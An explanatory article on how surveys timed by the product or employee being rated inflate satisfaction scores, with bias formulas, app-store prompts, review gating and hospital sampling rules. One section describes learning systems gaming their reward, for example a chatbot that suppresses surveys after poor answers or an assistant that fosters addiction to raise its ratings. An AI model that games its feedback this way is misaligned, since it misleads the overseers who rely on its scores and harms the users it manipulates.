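# Metric gaming by systems that control when their own feedback surveys are shown

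## How the choice of when to ask changes a satisfaction score

Metric gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure, with or without intent. It can happen with user satisfaction surveys, such as the star rating after a video call, the thumbs under a chatbot's answer, or the short questionnaire after a help desk call. Companies use the answers to judge products and staff, choose between versions of a product, and sometimes train software. Sometimes the product or employee being judged can also influence when the survey appears. That product or employee can then raise the score either by serving people better or by surveying them when they are likely to answer favorably.

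The *true score* is average satisfaction over all sessions (single uses of the product) or all users that the metric covers. The *measured score* is average satisfaction among those who saw a survey and answered it. The *asking rule* is whatever decides when a survey appears and who sees it. It may be a line of code that opens the survey after a completed order, a policy that a machine learning system learned from data, or an employee who chooses whether to send the link.

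Surveying one session in a hundred suits a metric that covers sessions but not one that covers users, because a daily visitor gets many more chances to answer than a monthly one. In *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019) describe this problem at LinkedIn, where surveying a fixed percentage of the members who had just used a feature would have over-represented its frequent users.

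A survey can supply both a metric, which is a number that people read, and a *reward*, which is a number that a learning system receives during training and adjusts its behaviour to increase. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning built on rewards. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes a DeepMind platform for studying how learning systems interfere with their own feedback, distinguishes two uses of reward that are usually combined. Reward as evaluation shows how well a system performs the intended task, and the system cannot influence it. Reward as feedback is the signal used in training, which the system often can influence in the real world. For a survey, the true score is the evaluation and the measured score is the feedback.

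### Four routes to a false score

*Selective asking* means showing surveys more often where good answers are likely. For example, a shopping app might show a survey after an on-time delivery but not after a late one. Even if everyone who sees the survey answers it honestly, the asking rule alone makes the score too high. This is therefore the easiest error for the system to exploit, and also the easiest to document, because a company can log the probability that it shows a survey.

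*Selective answering* occurs when some people who are shown a survey are more likely to answer it than others. A person's probability of answering is their *response propensity*, and *nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the size of this bias depends on both the share of people who don't answer and how much they differ from those who do. A low response rate therefore signals a risk of bias but doesn't prove it. The same volume cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also reports that people who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys than people who don't, even within the same demographic group, so the conventional adjustments don't remove the difference.

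Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Satisfaction surveys are prone to this because annoyed users may close the window without answering. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) describes the general case, in which the variable being measured affects whether people respond. The error can also make the score too low. Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesigned product are more likely to answer a survey than users of the old version are.

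Unhappy users may also leave before any survey reaches them. Suppose that 660 of 1,000 users are satisfied and that half of the other 340 give up on the product within the month. A flawless random survey of the remaining 830 would find that about 80% are satisfied. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found at Apple that people who got an unhelpful response from a voice assistant were less likely to use it again over the next few days, and pointed out that a survey of active users would therefore miss some of them. The National Research Council treats the loss of participants between rounds of a repeated survey as a form of nonresponse, but a product survey differs in practice because a person who has left isn't on this month's list of people to ask.

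Finally, a system can change what people feel or report. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that trains on its user's ratings and makes the user dependent on addictive games. Preferences for such games are easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up, although the user would not have endorsed the change beforehand. More crudely, an employee can tell customers that only top marks count. No sampling scheme helps here, because the answers themselves have changed.

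### The covariance formula

A single formula covers the first three of these. Let Y be 1 if the user is satisfied in a session and 0 if not. Let p be the probability that the session yields an answer, which is the probability that the survey appears multiplied by the user's response propensity. For a user who has already left, p is zero.

Write E for the average over all sessions that the metric covers. The true score is E[Y]. Each session contributes p answers on average, and Yp satisfied answers. Over a large number of sessions, then,

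measured score = E[Yp] / E[p].

The covariance of two quantities, which is positive when they tend to be high together, is Cov(Y, p) = E[Yp] − E[Y]E[p]. Solving this for E[Yp] and dividing by E[p] gives

measured score = E[Y] + Cov(Y, p) / E[p].

The last term is the whole error. It is zero if a session's chance of yielding an answer is uncorrelated with satisfaction, as when every session has the same chance. It is positive when satisfied sessions yield answers more often. Sending more surveys under the same rule doesn't shrink it, because doubling every p doubles both the covariance and E[p] and leaves their ratio unchanged.

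*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* traces the link between bias and this covariance to work by Bethlehem in 1988. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give a version that holds exactly for any observed data. In their version, the observed mean minus the true mean equals the covariance between Y and a yes-or-no marker for being in the data, divided by the share of the population in the data.

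The formula takes Y as given, so it needs another term when the system changes how people feel or what they report. If Z is the satisfaction people report after the system has influenced them, and Y is what they would have reported otherwise, the measured score includes an extra E[(Z − Y)p] / E[p], the average inflation among the answers received. Asking completely at random makes the covariance term zero but does not remove this one.

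How much can a weak link between satisfaction and answering matter? The statistician Meng showed in 2018 that the error of an unweighted mean is the product of three factors:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here the correlation is between Y and being in the data, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data showed a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and being in the data, so his voters were very slightly under-represented. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his vote share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 who all respond truthfully. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar correlation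 in a 2024 poll, around −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after a correction for turnout. These correlations arose without any pollster trying to miss Trump voters, and a product that chooses when to ask for feedback can create a much stronger one.

### A thousand sessions

Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 sessions and everyone who sees a survey answers it. In 600 sessions things go well, and 90% of those users are satisfied. In the other 400 something goes wrong, and 30% are satisfied. That makes 540 + 120 = 660 satisfied users, a true score of 66%. The software can distinguish the two kinds of session before it shows a survey, for example because the bad ones end in an error message.

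If it surveyed 10% of sessions regardless of kind, it would collect 60 answers from good sessions and 40 from bad ones. Of these, 54 + 12 = 66 would be positive, so the measured score would be correct. If it instead surveyed 15% of the good sessions and 2.5% of the bad, it would collect 90 answers from good sessions and 10 from bad ones. The total would still be 100, so the change would not show up in the response counts, but 81 + 3 = 84 answers would be positive and the measured score would rise to 84%. The formula gives the same 18-point difference, since E[p] is 0.1, the covariance is 0.084 − 0.066 = 0.018, and 0.018 divided by 0.1 is 0.18.

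Meng's correlation is about 0.13 here, nearly thirty times the figure for Trump voters in the 2024 poll. With a correlation that large, the hundred surveys give an estimate about as accurate as seven randomly chosen ones would. A hundred thousand answers from a million sessions would be no more accurate.

An analyst can't detect any of this from the answers alone. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) review methods for samples with unknown selection probabilities in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*. They stress that an analyst cannot identify the correlation from such a sample without outside information or assumptions. A score of 84% could also come from software that asks completely at random, if satisfied users were 2.7 times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, or from software that really does satisfy 84% of its users.

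### What weighting can repair

If the company knows the asking probabilities, it can correct the score with *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each answer by 1 divided by its probability of being collected. An answer after a good session counts 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times, and an answer after a bad session counts 1/0.025, or 40 times. The 81 satisfied answers from good sessions then represent 540 sessions, and the 3 from bad sessions represent 120. The total is 660 satisfied sessions out of 1,000, which returns the score to 66%.

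An answer arrives with probability p and is weighted by 1/p when it does, so on average each session contributes its own Y. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, prove this for recommender systems, where people mostly rate films they like. They also test it on a set of film ratings in which they had filled in every value, so they knew the right answer. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings less likely to appear, and used them to grade deliberately flawed predictions. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one. Its true average error was 0.102 stars; the plain average over visible ratings gave 0.011, and the weighted estimate gave 0.102. Another set wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved four. Its true error was only 0.026, but the plain average gave 0.173. The plain average therefore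 ranked the two sets in the wrong order, which is worse than misstating their errors if the purpose is to choose between them. Engineers can use the same weights when they train a model to predict satisfaction.

Weighting makes the score less precise. In the example, ten answers now represent 400 sessions, so changing one of them from unhappy to happy moves the score by 4 points. The standard error is about 6 points, compared with a little under 5 for a hundred surveys spread evenly. Schnabel and colleagues accept this loss of precision, which is plainly worthwhile to correct a bias of 18 points.

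The weights also have to be accurate. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish an experimental setting, in which the system decides what to reveal and the probabilities are known, from an observational one, in which users take part in the selection and analysts must estimate the probabilities. A satisfaction survey usually combines the two. The company can record how likely it was to ask each person, but it has to estimate how likely each person was to answer, and that estimate is least reliable when satisfaction itself affects whether people answer. Weighting by the probability of asking corrects for selective asking but not for selective answering.

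Every session must also have a nonzero chance of being surveyed. Suppose the software never surveys a bad session and takes all 100 surveys from good ones. The measured score is 90%. Weighting can't correct it, because there are no answers from bad sessions to count more heavily, and the two standard formulas give different results. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides the weighted sum by the known number of sessions and gives 54%, because it counts the 400 bad sessions as dissatisfied. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights and gives 90%, because it leaves those sessions out. With these data, the true score could be anywhere between 54% and 94%. This is why Kim and Wang define a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection that is above zero.

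### The incentive, and why nobody has to intend it

Suppose the makers of the software with the 84% satisfaction score have time for only one project. They could improve bad sessions enough to raise satisfaction with them from 30% to 50%, or they could stop surveying users after bad sessions.

| Situation | Surveys after good sessions | Surveys after bad sessions | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
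| Equal chance for every session | 60 | 40 | 66% | 66% |
| More surveys after good sessions | 90 | 10 | 66% | 84% |
| Same asking rule, bad sessions improved | 90 | 10 | 74% | 86% |
| No surveys after bad sessions | 100 | 0 | 66% | 90% |

The repair raises the true score by 8 points but the measured score by only 2, because bad sessions make up 40% of use but only 10% of survey answers. Dropping the surveys in bad sessions raises the measured score by 6 points without changing the true score, and presumably costs much less. Even a team that never changes the asking rule gets bad guidance from it, because raising satisfaction in good sessions from 90% to 95% adds 3 points to the true score but 4.5 to the measured score.

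A team can unintentionally inflate its satisfaction score through ordinary A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares a metric between them. If the versions differ only in what triggers the survey, the one that asks after successful sessions will score higher, and the team will keep it. The test will be statistically sound, but random assignment guarantees only that the trigger caused the difference in the measured score, not that anyone is happier.

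*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), from Google, shows that comparisons of survey scores can be biased even when the versions differ in substance and users are assigned to them at random, because the same traits can affect both sentiment and willingness to answer. It therefore separates a change's effect on all users from its effect on users who saw the change and responded. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes a related problem in tests of Snapchat. Camera speed can be measured only for people who open the camera, so a change that affects who opens it also changes the population being measured, even with careful randomisation. *A Dirty Dozen*, by Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft and reports that even professional teams often misread changes in their metrics.

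A support worker whose bonus depends on her average rating can raise it in the same way if she decides which customers receive the survey. Sparing a furious customer another email may feel like tact, and she may never think of it as a way to earn more. Survey organisations face a similar problem. The National Research Council cautions that judging fieldwork by response rate can encourage interviewers to pursue the remaining people who are most likely to agree to take part, which won't necessarily reduce bias.

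A learned policy needs even less insight, because training doesn't require the system to represent the difference between users being satisfied overall and the sample favouring satisfied users. Suppose a reinforcement learning system controls when the survey appears and receives the average answer as its reward. During training it shows the survey after many kinds of sessions, receives more reward when most of the surveyed sessions went well, and shifts towards surveying after such sessions. This assumes that sessions without an answer are left out of the average; if each one counted as a zero, withholding surveys would lower the reward.

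In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term "reward process" for everything that produces an agent's reward: the program that computes it, the mechanism that collects data for that program, and any means by which users can update the program. *Reward tampering* occurs when a learning agent interferes with this process instead of doing its task. The agent may alter the program or the feedback that trains it. It may also leave the program intact and corrupt its inputs, as in their example of a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. Selective asking looks more like the car example, because the program that averages the survey answers works as designed but receives a biased set of answers.

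Whether selective survey timing counts as input tampering depends on what the designers meant the system to control. Everitt and colleagues use the term when an agent pushes the relation between the world and the reward program's inputs beyond its intended range. If designers let the system decide when to show the survey and reward it for a high average score, any rule for when to ask is arguably within that range, and the system is gaming a badly chosen objective. A chatbot that is only meant to answer questions, but learns to suppress the survey window after a poor answer, is a clearer case of tampering. The distinction is blurry in Everitt and colleagues' own account, which at one point classes input tampering as a type of gaming.

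Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues for the sake of reward, to bring something about if it can do so and if doing so raises the reward it observes. In the 1,000-session example, software that controls its own survey trigger meets both conditions. Choosing when to ask would therefore raise its observed reward, but a given system may still be unable to find the rule for doing so. The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can prove that such a goal is absent, but not that it is present.

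## App-store rating prompts: developers choose the moment

Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store show each app's average star rating, which people often check before they download. Lähteenlahti writes in *How to hack your app store ratings*, a guide for developers on the site of the subscription-software company RevenueCat, that both stores also place higher-rated apps higher in their search results. The true score would be the average satisfaction of everyone who uses the app. The measured score combines ratings from people who went to the store unprompted and people who answered a prompt inside the app. The developer writes the asking rule for those prompts, within limits that Apple and Google set.

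### How an app requests a rating

On an iPhone, the developer inserts a call to Apple's review-request function in the app's code. When a user reaches that point, the call goes to StoreKit, the part of Apple's software that handles App Store features. StoreKit may do nothing. According to Apple's *requestReview()*, the reference page for an older version of the function, App Store policy determines whether the prompt appears. Apple's design guidance, *Ratings and reviews*, states that the system checks whether the person has already given feedback. If not, it can display a standard box that asks for a star rating and an optional written review. The person can answer or dismiss it with one tap.

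The same person sees an app's rating prompt at most three times in any 365 days. Someone who has already rated the app sees it again only in a new version and only after more than 365 days, according to Apple documentation quoted in *SKStoreReviewController.requestReview limits not working*, a developer's post on Apple's developer forum. Users can also turn the prompts off for all apps at once, although Gruber (2026) notes that they are on by default.

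Android works similarly. The app calls launchReviewFlow, and the Play Store decides whether to show a card with five stars and a comment box. Google limits how often each person can see the card but doesn't publish the limit. It warns developers that a second request within, say, a month may not bring up the card. Developers may not resize the card, restyle it or cover any part of it.

Neither platform reports to the app whether the prompt appeared or whether the person left a rating, as Draftbit's *How do I ask for an App Store review* explains. This makes inverse propensity weighting difficult, because the developer knows which sessions led to a request but not which requests led to a rating. Apple and Google can see the prompts and the ratings, but they don't automatically know about sessions without a request.

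### Choosing the moment

Developers mainly control when the rating prompt appears, and Apple, which publishes the score, encourages them to ask selectively. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises asking "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction with your app", such as after they complete an action, level or task. The idea is older than Apple's standard prompt. Smashing Magazine's *A Better Way To Request App Ratings* (2014) praised the to-do app Clear for asking just after people had emptied their lists and were feeling good.

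Apple's sample code in *Requesting App Store reviews* shows that a rule can exclude dissatisfied users without measuring satisfaction. The sample app requests a review only if the user has completed a three-step process at least four times, has paused on the final screen, and hasn't already been asked in the current version. Apple calls the number four arbitrary and explains that experienced users can give better feedback. But suppose each attempt has a one-in-five chance of failing and people delete the app after a failure. Only 41% of users would complete the process four times, and the app would never request a review from anyone who had already experienced a failure.

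The Financial Times drew wider attention to the practice in September 2020, in a report that Slashdot's *How App Developers Manipulate Your Mood To Boost Ranking* quotes at length. According to the newspaper, games ask for a rating just after a high score, banking apps on payday, gambling apps after a perfect blackjack hand, and a sports app only while the user's team is winning. It distinguished these methods, which stay within Apple's rules, from the fake-rating services that Apple had spent a decade trying to suppress. Saoud Khalifah, chief executive of Fakespot, which checks whether online reviews are authentic, told the paper that developers can use machine learning to learn when a user is more likely to leave a positive review.

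Khalifah described what developers can do and called their algorithms "very hush-hush", so we can't infer much from his remark about how many of them do it. The quoted passage also doesn't name the apps behind the four examples. Developer documentation supports the more ordinary triggers. Replit, a company whose tools people use to build apps, recommends asking after a win, a new high score or a level up. Appbrew's *App Review FAQs* describes a prompt that appears after a successful order in all of the company's Android shopping apps. The newspaper is the only source for the payday and blackjack examples.

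One Slashdot commenter objected to the headline's claim of manipulation because the apps detect a good mood and don't cause it. That is mostly right, but rating an app is different from rating a single session. A person who would give a card game three stars on reflection may give it five after a perfect hand, so the timing can raise the same person's rating as well as select happier people.

Lähteenlahti gives developers working code for a more systematic version, which he calls a "happiness engine". In his example, opening the app earns 1 point, using a key feature earns 5 and buying a subscription earns 10. The points fade, with half-lives of one day for opening the app, two days for using the feature and fourteen days for subscribing. If b is the number of points for an action, a its age in days and h its half-life, then

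happiness score = sum over all actions of b × 0.5^(a/h).

The app requests a rating when the score is at least 16 and at least 14 days have passed since the last request.

Despite its name, the engine measures how much someone uses the app. None of the actions in the example subtracts points, so a crash or a failed payment has no effect unless it makes the person use the app less. Someone who opens the app and uses the feature once a day passes 16 points on the sixth day, while someone who does so every other day levels off at about 11 and never sees a prompt unless they subscribe. Without a prompt, people can affect the average rating only by going to the store themselves. Frequent use is also a poor sign of satisfaction in some apps. For example, a person may open a banking app every day because a transfer is stuck. Lähteenlahti reports no before-and-after ratings from apps that adopted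 the engine, so its effect on scores is unknown.

### Review gating

A developer can also ask people whether they are satisfied and send only the satisfied ones to the public rating, a practice called *review gating*. Critical Moments (2024) describes a typical version that first shows an imitation of the rating prompt. People who choose five stars then see the real prompt, while those who choose four or fewer get an internal feedback form. Lähteenlahti recommends a yes-or-no version as the simplest way to raise a rating.

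Gating has a legitimate use, because a developer who learns of a complaint can try to fix it, as the app development firm Steamclock (2019) points out. But gating distorts the public score more than good timing does, because it selects users by the satisfaction they report, whereas a developer who relies on timing has to guess who is satisfied. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, if everyone answered honestly, gating would send only the 660 satisfied users to the store, and the measured score would be 100%.

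Apple's standard prompt was partly a response to developers' own prompts. Gruber (2017) reported its main terms that January, including a limit of three requests a year that isn't reset when a developer releases an update. Apple introduced the prompt in iOS 10.3 and at first let developers keep their own. Later that year, MacStories' *Apps Can No Longer Use Custom Review Prompts; Apple Mandates Standardized Method* reported that Apple had banned custom prompts. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines on Spam, Push Notifications* (2020) quoted the ban as "we will disallow custom review prompts", and the February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* uses the same wording.

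Apple's guideline on custom review prompts doesn't specify whether a preliminary question counts as one. Steamclock warned that Apple could easily treat it as one. Another guideline forbids manipulating reviews, which gives Apple a second reason to reject a gated app.

Google forbids apps from asking the user any question before or during the rating request, such as "Do you like the app?" Lähteenlahti's guide suggests asking almost the same question, "Are you enjoying [app name]?", so a developer who did this on Android would break Google's guidelines. Google has no similar objection to inferring satisfaction from behaviour.

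US law is less clear. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, and certain ways of suppressing reviews. It took effect on 21 October 2024, and courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly violate it. According to National Law Review, the rule does not specifically prohibit a business from asking for reviews only from customers it thinks are happy, but conduct outside the rule can still violate the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices.

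The US car dealers' association, NADA, is more cautious. It advises that requests sent only to customers a dealership believes are happy fall outside an exemption for general requests, and so could violate the rule. The two readings are closer than they seem, because a practice outside the exemption is illegal only if another provision prohibits it.

The FTC's separate guidance for marketers is stricter than the rule. LexBlog summarises it as advice not to ask only customers likely to write positive reviews. Near Media's *FTC's Review Guidelines Part I* reads it as disallowing review gating, but doubts how far the agency can enforce it. Taken literally, LexBlog's summary would cover a happiness engine as well as a preliminary question, since both select people likely to be favourable. That would put the guidance in tension with Apple's advice to ask when satisfaction is likely.

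### The developers' defence

Developers defend these prompts by arguing that people who review an app unprompted aren't typical users. Lähteenlahti argues that people are much more willing to complain in public than to praise, so a good app can have a poor rating. He cites no data, but the explanation is plausible because satisfied users have little reason to stop what they are doing and find the review page. Not prompting can also put a developer at a disadvantage. A developer of astronomy and weather apps, commenting on Slashdot, avoided pop-ups and got very few reviews, while competing with apps that pushed for them.

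The standard prompt lets people rate an app in a tap or two, which should bring in people with milder opinions. Developers can also argue that a request after a completed task interrupts nobody, and that people who know an app well give more useful ratings. On this view, an app without prompts has a misleadingly low score, and prompting corrects it.

This is a good argument for prompting, but prompts at random moments would correct the same bias. Suppose 100,000 people each use an app once. As before, 60% of sessions go well and satisfy 90% of users, while 40% go badly and satisfy 30%, so the true score is 66%. If 0.1% of satisfied users and 0.5% of dissatisfied users rate the app unprompted, they leave 66 favourable ratings and 170 unfavourable ones, for a score of 28%. The table shows what happens when the developer adds prompts, assuming everyone who sees one answers.

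| Ratings included in the average | With 1,000 prompted ratings | With 5,000 prompted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted ratings, plus prompts after random sessions | 59% | 64% |
| Unprompted ratings, plus prompts after good sessions only | 78% | 87% |

As the number of random prompts grows, the average gets closer to the true score of 66%. Prompts after good sessions move the average from below the true score to above it, approaching 90%.

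After 1,000 random prompts, the score is still 7 points too low. Slightly favourable timing would close the gap, since the average would be 66% if 75% of the prompted ratings came from good sessions. But a developer would have to know the true score to know when to stop, and would gain by going further. Collecting more random ratings reduces the gap without requiring the true score, and in this example a store could remove it by averaging only the randomly prompted ratings.

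An app could randomize its rating prompts without interrupting people by waiting for a natural pause and then deciding at random whether to ask. A game pauses after defeats as well as victories, and a shopping app can ask after late deliveries as easily as after on-time ones. Developers who want informed ratings have good reason to wait until people have used the app for a while, but not to wait until they have succeeded.

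Even if apps showed rating prompts at random, users would still choose whether to answer. Several commenters on Slashdot wrote that they give one star to any app that interrupts them for a rating, and other people dismiss the prompt whatever they think of the app.

Another commenter saw nothing wrong with good timing and compared it to choosing the right moment to ask a parent for ten dollars. But a parent's generous mood costs only the parent, whereas strangers rely on an app's rating when they decide what to download.

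Apple's ban on custom prompts in 2017 might have provided evidence about the size of these biases. AppFollow, which sells review-management tools, predicted in *How Apple's new guidelines will affect app average rating* that the official prompt would let more negative ratings through, but it is unclear how far average ratings actually moved. Even a careful before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the ban on gating should have lowered ratings while an easier prompt should have brought in more contented users. Apple also lets developers reset their summary rating when they release a new version, which removes old ratings from the average. A rise in ratings could mean either that prompts had corrected the bias of unprompted reviews or that developers had learned to ask at better moments.

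### Why a yearly cap doesn't constrain timing

Apple's limit of three prompts a year reduces pestering but does little to make the score more accurate. If someone uses an app 300 times a year and 180 of those sessions go well, the developer can place all three requests after good sessions. With a limit of thirty, the developer could still place every request after a good session, and the expected score would be the same. More generally, the covariance formula shows that reducing every session's chance of yielding an answer by the same factor leaves the error unchanged.

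A cap can make timing matter more, because a badly timed request uses up one of a few chances. AppFollow told developers to choose the time and place wisely because they have only three chances a year. Google similarly tells developers to "target the best possible moment" because its quota can change. A developer commenting on Jones's question *Controlling SKStoreReviewController display frequency* reported that their app requested a review every time a user reached a certain point, and iOS showed all three of the year's prompts in a row. In a forum thread titled *What's the best way to improve my app's rating*, one developer told another that although you can't control what people say, "you can control when they're prompted".

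The cap may not always work, either. In *Urgent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the makers of a Czech timetable app reported that the prompt seemed to be appearing far too often and estimated that dozens of negative reviews mentioned it. Their evidence came from users' complaints, and Apple hasn't confirmed a fault.

Apple restricts timing in one respect. In 2026 it began rejecting apps that ask for a rating during onboarding, the introductory screens people see before they use an app properly. RevenueCat describes this as new enforcement of an existing rule. That is more plausible than the rule change reported in InternetUA's *Apple посилює правила App Store* (2026), because the ban on manipulating reviews that the article quotes was already in the February guidelines. RevenueCat says some apps had been collecting thousands of five-star ratings from people who hadn't yet done anything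 meaningful in them, though it names no apps and gives no data. Its account seems to conflict with Apple's warning that people may leave worse feedback if an app asks too early.

Apple now rejects rating prompts shown during onboarding, but developers can still choose among the other favourable moments. RevenueCat advises affected developers to build the happiness engine instead.

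## Service staff and US hospitals: who sends the survey, and when

In many service jobs, employees have the same kind of control over surveys that developers have over an app's rating prompt. A call-centre agent may decide whether to transfer a caller to the survey line, and a car salesperson may enter the email address that receives the questionnaire. A restaurant server can point out the survey link to cheerful customers and not mention it to those who waited an hour for food. Employees have a reason to use that control if their bonus, shifts or job depend on the answers.

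### Withholding surveys and pleading for high scores

An employee can withhold the survey from customers who seem unhappy, which is selective asking, or plead for a high score, which changes what customers report. Suppose an agent takes 100 calls and everyone who receives a survey answers it. As in the earlier example, 54 of the 60 callers whose calls go well are satisfied, as are 12 of the 40 whose calls go badly.

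| What the agent does | Callers surveyed | Favourable answers | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys everyone and says nothing | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| Withholds the survey after half of the bad calls | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Surveys everyone and persuades half of the dissatisfied callers | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| Does both | 80 | 70 | 88% |

If a manager sent surveys to randomly chosen callers, the agent could no longer withhold them and the 75% would fall back to 66%. But an agent who pleaded with every caller would still score 83%, because whoever received the survey would already have heard the plea. A manager can also detect withholding by counting the calls that had no survey, whereas detecting a plea requires someone to listen to the call.

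*Customer surveys have taken over the world*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes several cases of staff pleading for high scores. After Brian Wille bought a minivan from a Honda dealership in Tennessee, he received calls asking him to rate the purchase and affirm that everything was excellent. He said staff "coach you to give them a five" and that nobody wants to give a three because of the follow-up calls. Chris Scott had bought at least five vehicles there and liked the service, but he stopped answering the surveys years ago, especially after a technician told him that the dealership regarded anything less than a perfect score as "terrible". The pressure can therefore inflate some scores and lead other customers, including satisfied ones, to stop answering.

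The dealership's staff call customers after two days, one month and six months. They collect at least 300 completed surveys a month, but the number of surveys doesn't correct for the pressure.

Vivek Astvansh, a business school professor, told the newspaper that a car salesperson had offered him free floor mats in exchange for a good rating on an upcoming survey. Astvansh recommends taking responsibility for the survey away from the person who makes the sale. A car-industry executive made a similar point about the market research company J.D. Power, whose surveys come from third parties. An outside surveyor spares customers from answering in front of the salesperson and, with a complete customer list, can prevent salespeople from withholding surveys. It can't prevent offers like the free floor mats, because a salesperson can make them before the survey arrives.

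Some tactics are harder to classify. Adriana Bourgeois, who answered AT&T billing calls for the call-centre company Teleperformance, said that employees would tell callers they were getting a rebate as a special favour, when every caller got it. A caller who believed this might actually be more satisfied, but only because the employee had misled them. Bourgeois also complained, reasonably, that callers who were angry with AT&T could express it only by giving the employee a low rating. Her score therefore partly measured policies that she couldn't change.

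These accounts show that staff coach customers, but not how much the coaching raises scores. None of them involves a withheld survey, and it is unclear how common withholding is. The newspaper also cites *Reputation Inflation*, a 2019 study of an online labour marketplace by Filippas, Horton and Golden. According to the newspaper's summary, good ratings rose dramatically when raters knew that their answers weren't confidential and could keep someone from getting a future job. This suggests that customers may inflate a score to protect a worker even when nobody asks them to.

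The dealership's general manager, William Berryman, defends the surveys as a source of improvements. Service customers kept complaining about a shuttle van, so he paid for Uber rides instead, and reported satisfaction went up. A survey with inflated scores can still reveal a specific problem, and it can show whether a change helped if staff press customers equally hard before and after.

### The American hospital survey

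Hospital staff have much less control over the US government's patient survey, HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, sets its rules. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), the scores published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million completed surveys at 4,349 hospitals.

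The questionnaire has 32 questions, 22 of them about the hospital stay. CMS mainly reports "top-box" scores, the percentage of patients who choose the most favourable answer. For the overall hospital rating, CMS's *Summary Analyses* defines the top box as a 9 or 10 out of 10.

Hospitals have strong reasons to want high scores. CMS publishes the scores so that patients can compare hospitals, and uses them in Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, a programme that ties part of a hospital's Medicare payment to its performance. A hospital with poor scores can't easily opt out, because most general hospitals face a financial penalty if they don't take part.

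### Random sampling and the discharge list

Each month, the hospital supplies a list of the patients it has discharged. The organisation running the survey removes ineligible patients, such as children, patients who didn't stay overnight and those with a psychiatric diagnosis. It also removes other groups, including prisoners and people discharged to nursing homes, and then duplicates from the same household. It draws a random sample from everyone left, which stops staff from choosing patients who seem pleased. In one of CMS's examples, a hospital samples 40% of each day's eligible patients, so it randomly sorts a list of ten and surveys the first four.

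Removing unhappy patients from the list would keep them from being surveyed. CMS's *DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines* (2024), the draft of the protocol now in force, therefore requires the sampler to keep patients whose eligibility is uncertain. Patients with a missing address or phone number also stay on the list while the sampler looks for it. A hospital that leaves anyone off the list it supplies must report its total number of discharges, how many people it left off, and why. These reports would reveal an unusual number of exclusions, but a hospital that wrongly excluded a few patients might escape notice.

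A hospital may survey some units at higher rates than others, but only with CMS's permission and with records that allow CMS to weight the answers. In the agency's example, three units discharge 20, 40 and 100 eligible patients, and the hospital samples ten from each. The sampling rates are 50%, 25% and 10%, so each answer counts 2, 4 or 10 times under inverse propensity weighting. Suppose all thirty patients answer and the units' top-box scores are 90%, 80% and 60%. The plain average is 77%, but the weighted average is 69% because most patients stayed in the lowest-rated unit. Without the weights, a hospital could raise its score by oversampling its best small unit.

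Hospitals need at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters, unless they are too small to get that many. They must sample patients every month and can't stop when they reach 300. Otherwise a hospital could watch its running average and stop when it happened to be high. With 300 answers and a true score of 72%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the average could be a few points too high by chance. The monthly requirement also prevents a hospital from surveying only in seasons when its wards are quiet.

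Many hospitals also run their own satisfaction surveys. CMS requires them to draw the HCAHPS sample first, and no other contact with a patient may affect that patient's chance of receiving HCAHPS. Hospitals therefore may not practice review gating by using their own surveys to find satisfied patients and sending HCAHPS only to them.

### The 42-day window

The first contact must come between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge (CMS, 2024). Hospitals therefore can't hand out the questionnaire at the bedside, where patients might worry about offending the nurses still caring for them, or wait several months in the hope that memories of a bad experience will fade.

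CMS also sets the reminder schedule. In the mail version, patients who haven't answered receive a second questionnaire about 21 days after the first, and data collection ends after 49 days. The surveyor must complete this schedule for every sampled patient, even after collecting 300 answers. A hospital therefore can't send reminders only to patients it expects to answer favourably, or stop sending reminders once its score looks good.

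### Approved vendors

Hospitals can hire a CMS-approved survey vendor or apply to run the survey themselves. Almost all hire a vendor. In the second quarter of 2025, CMS counted 18 approved vendors, which handled 99.98% of surveys, and 18 hospitals that ran their own. Using a vendor stops nurses and managers from deciding who receives a questionnaire or discarding unfavorable responses.

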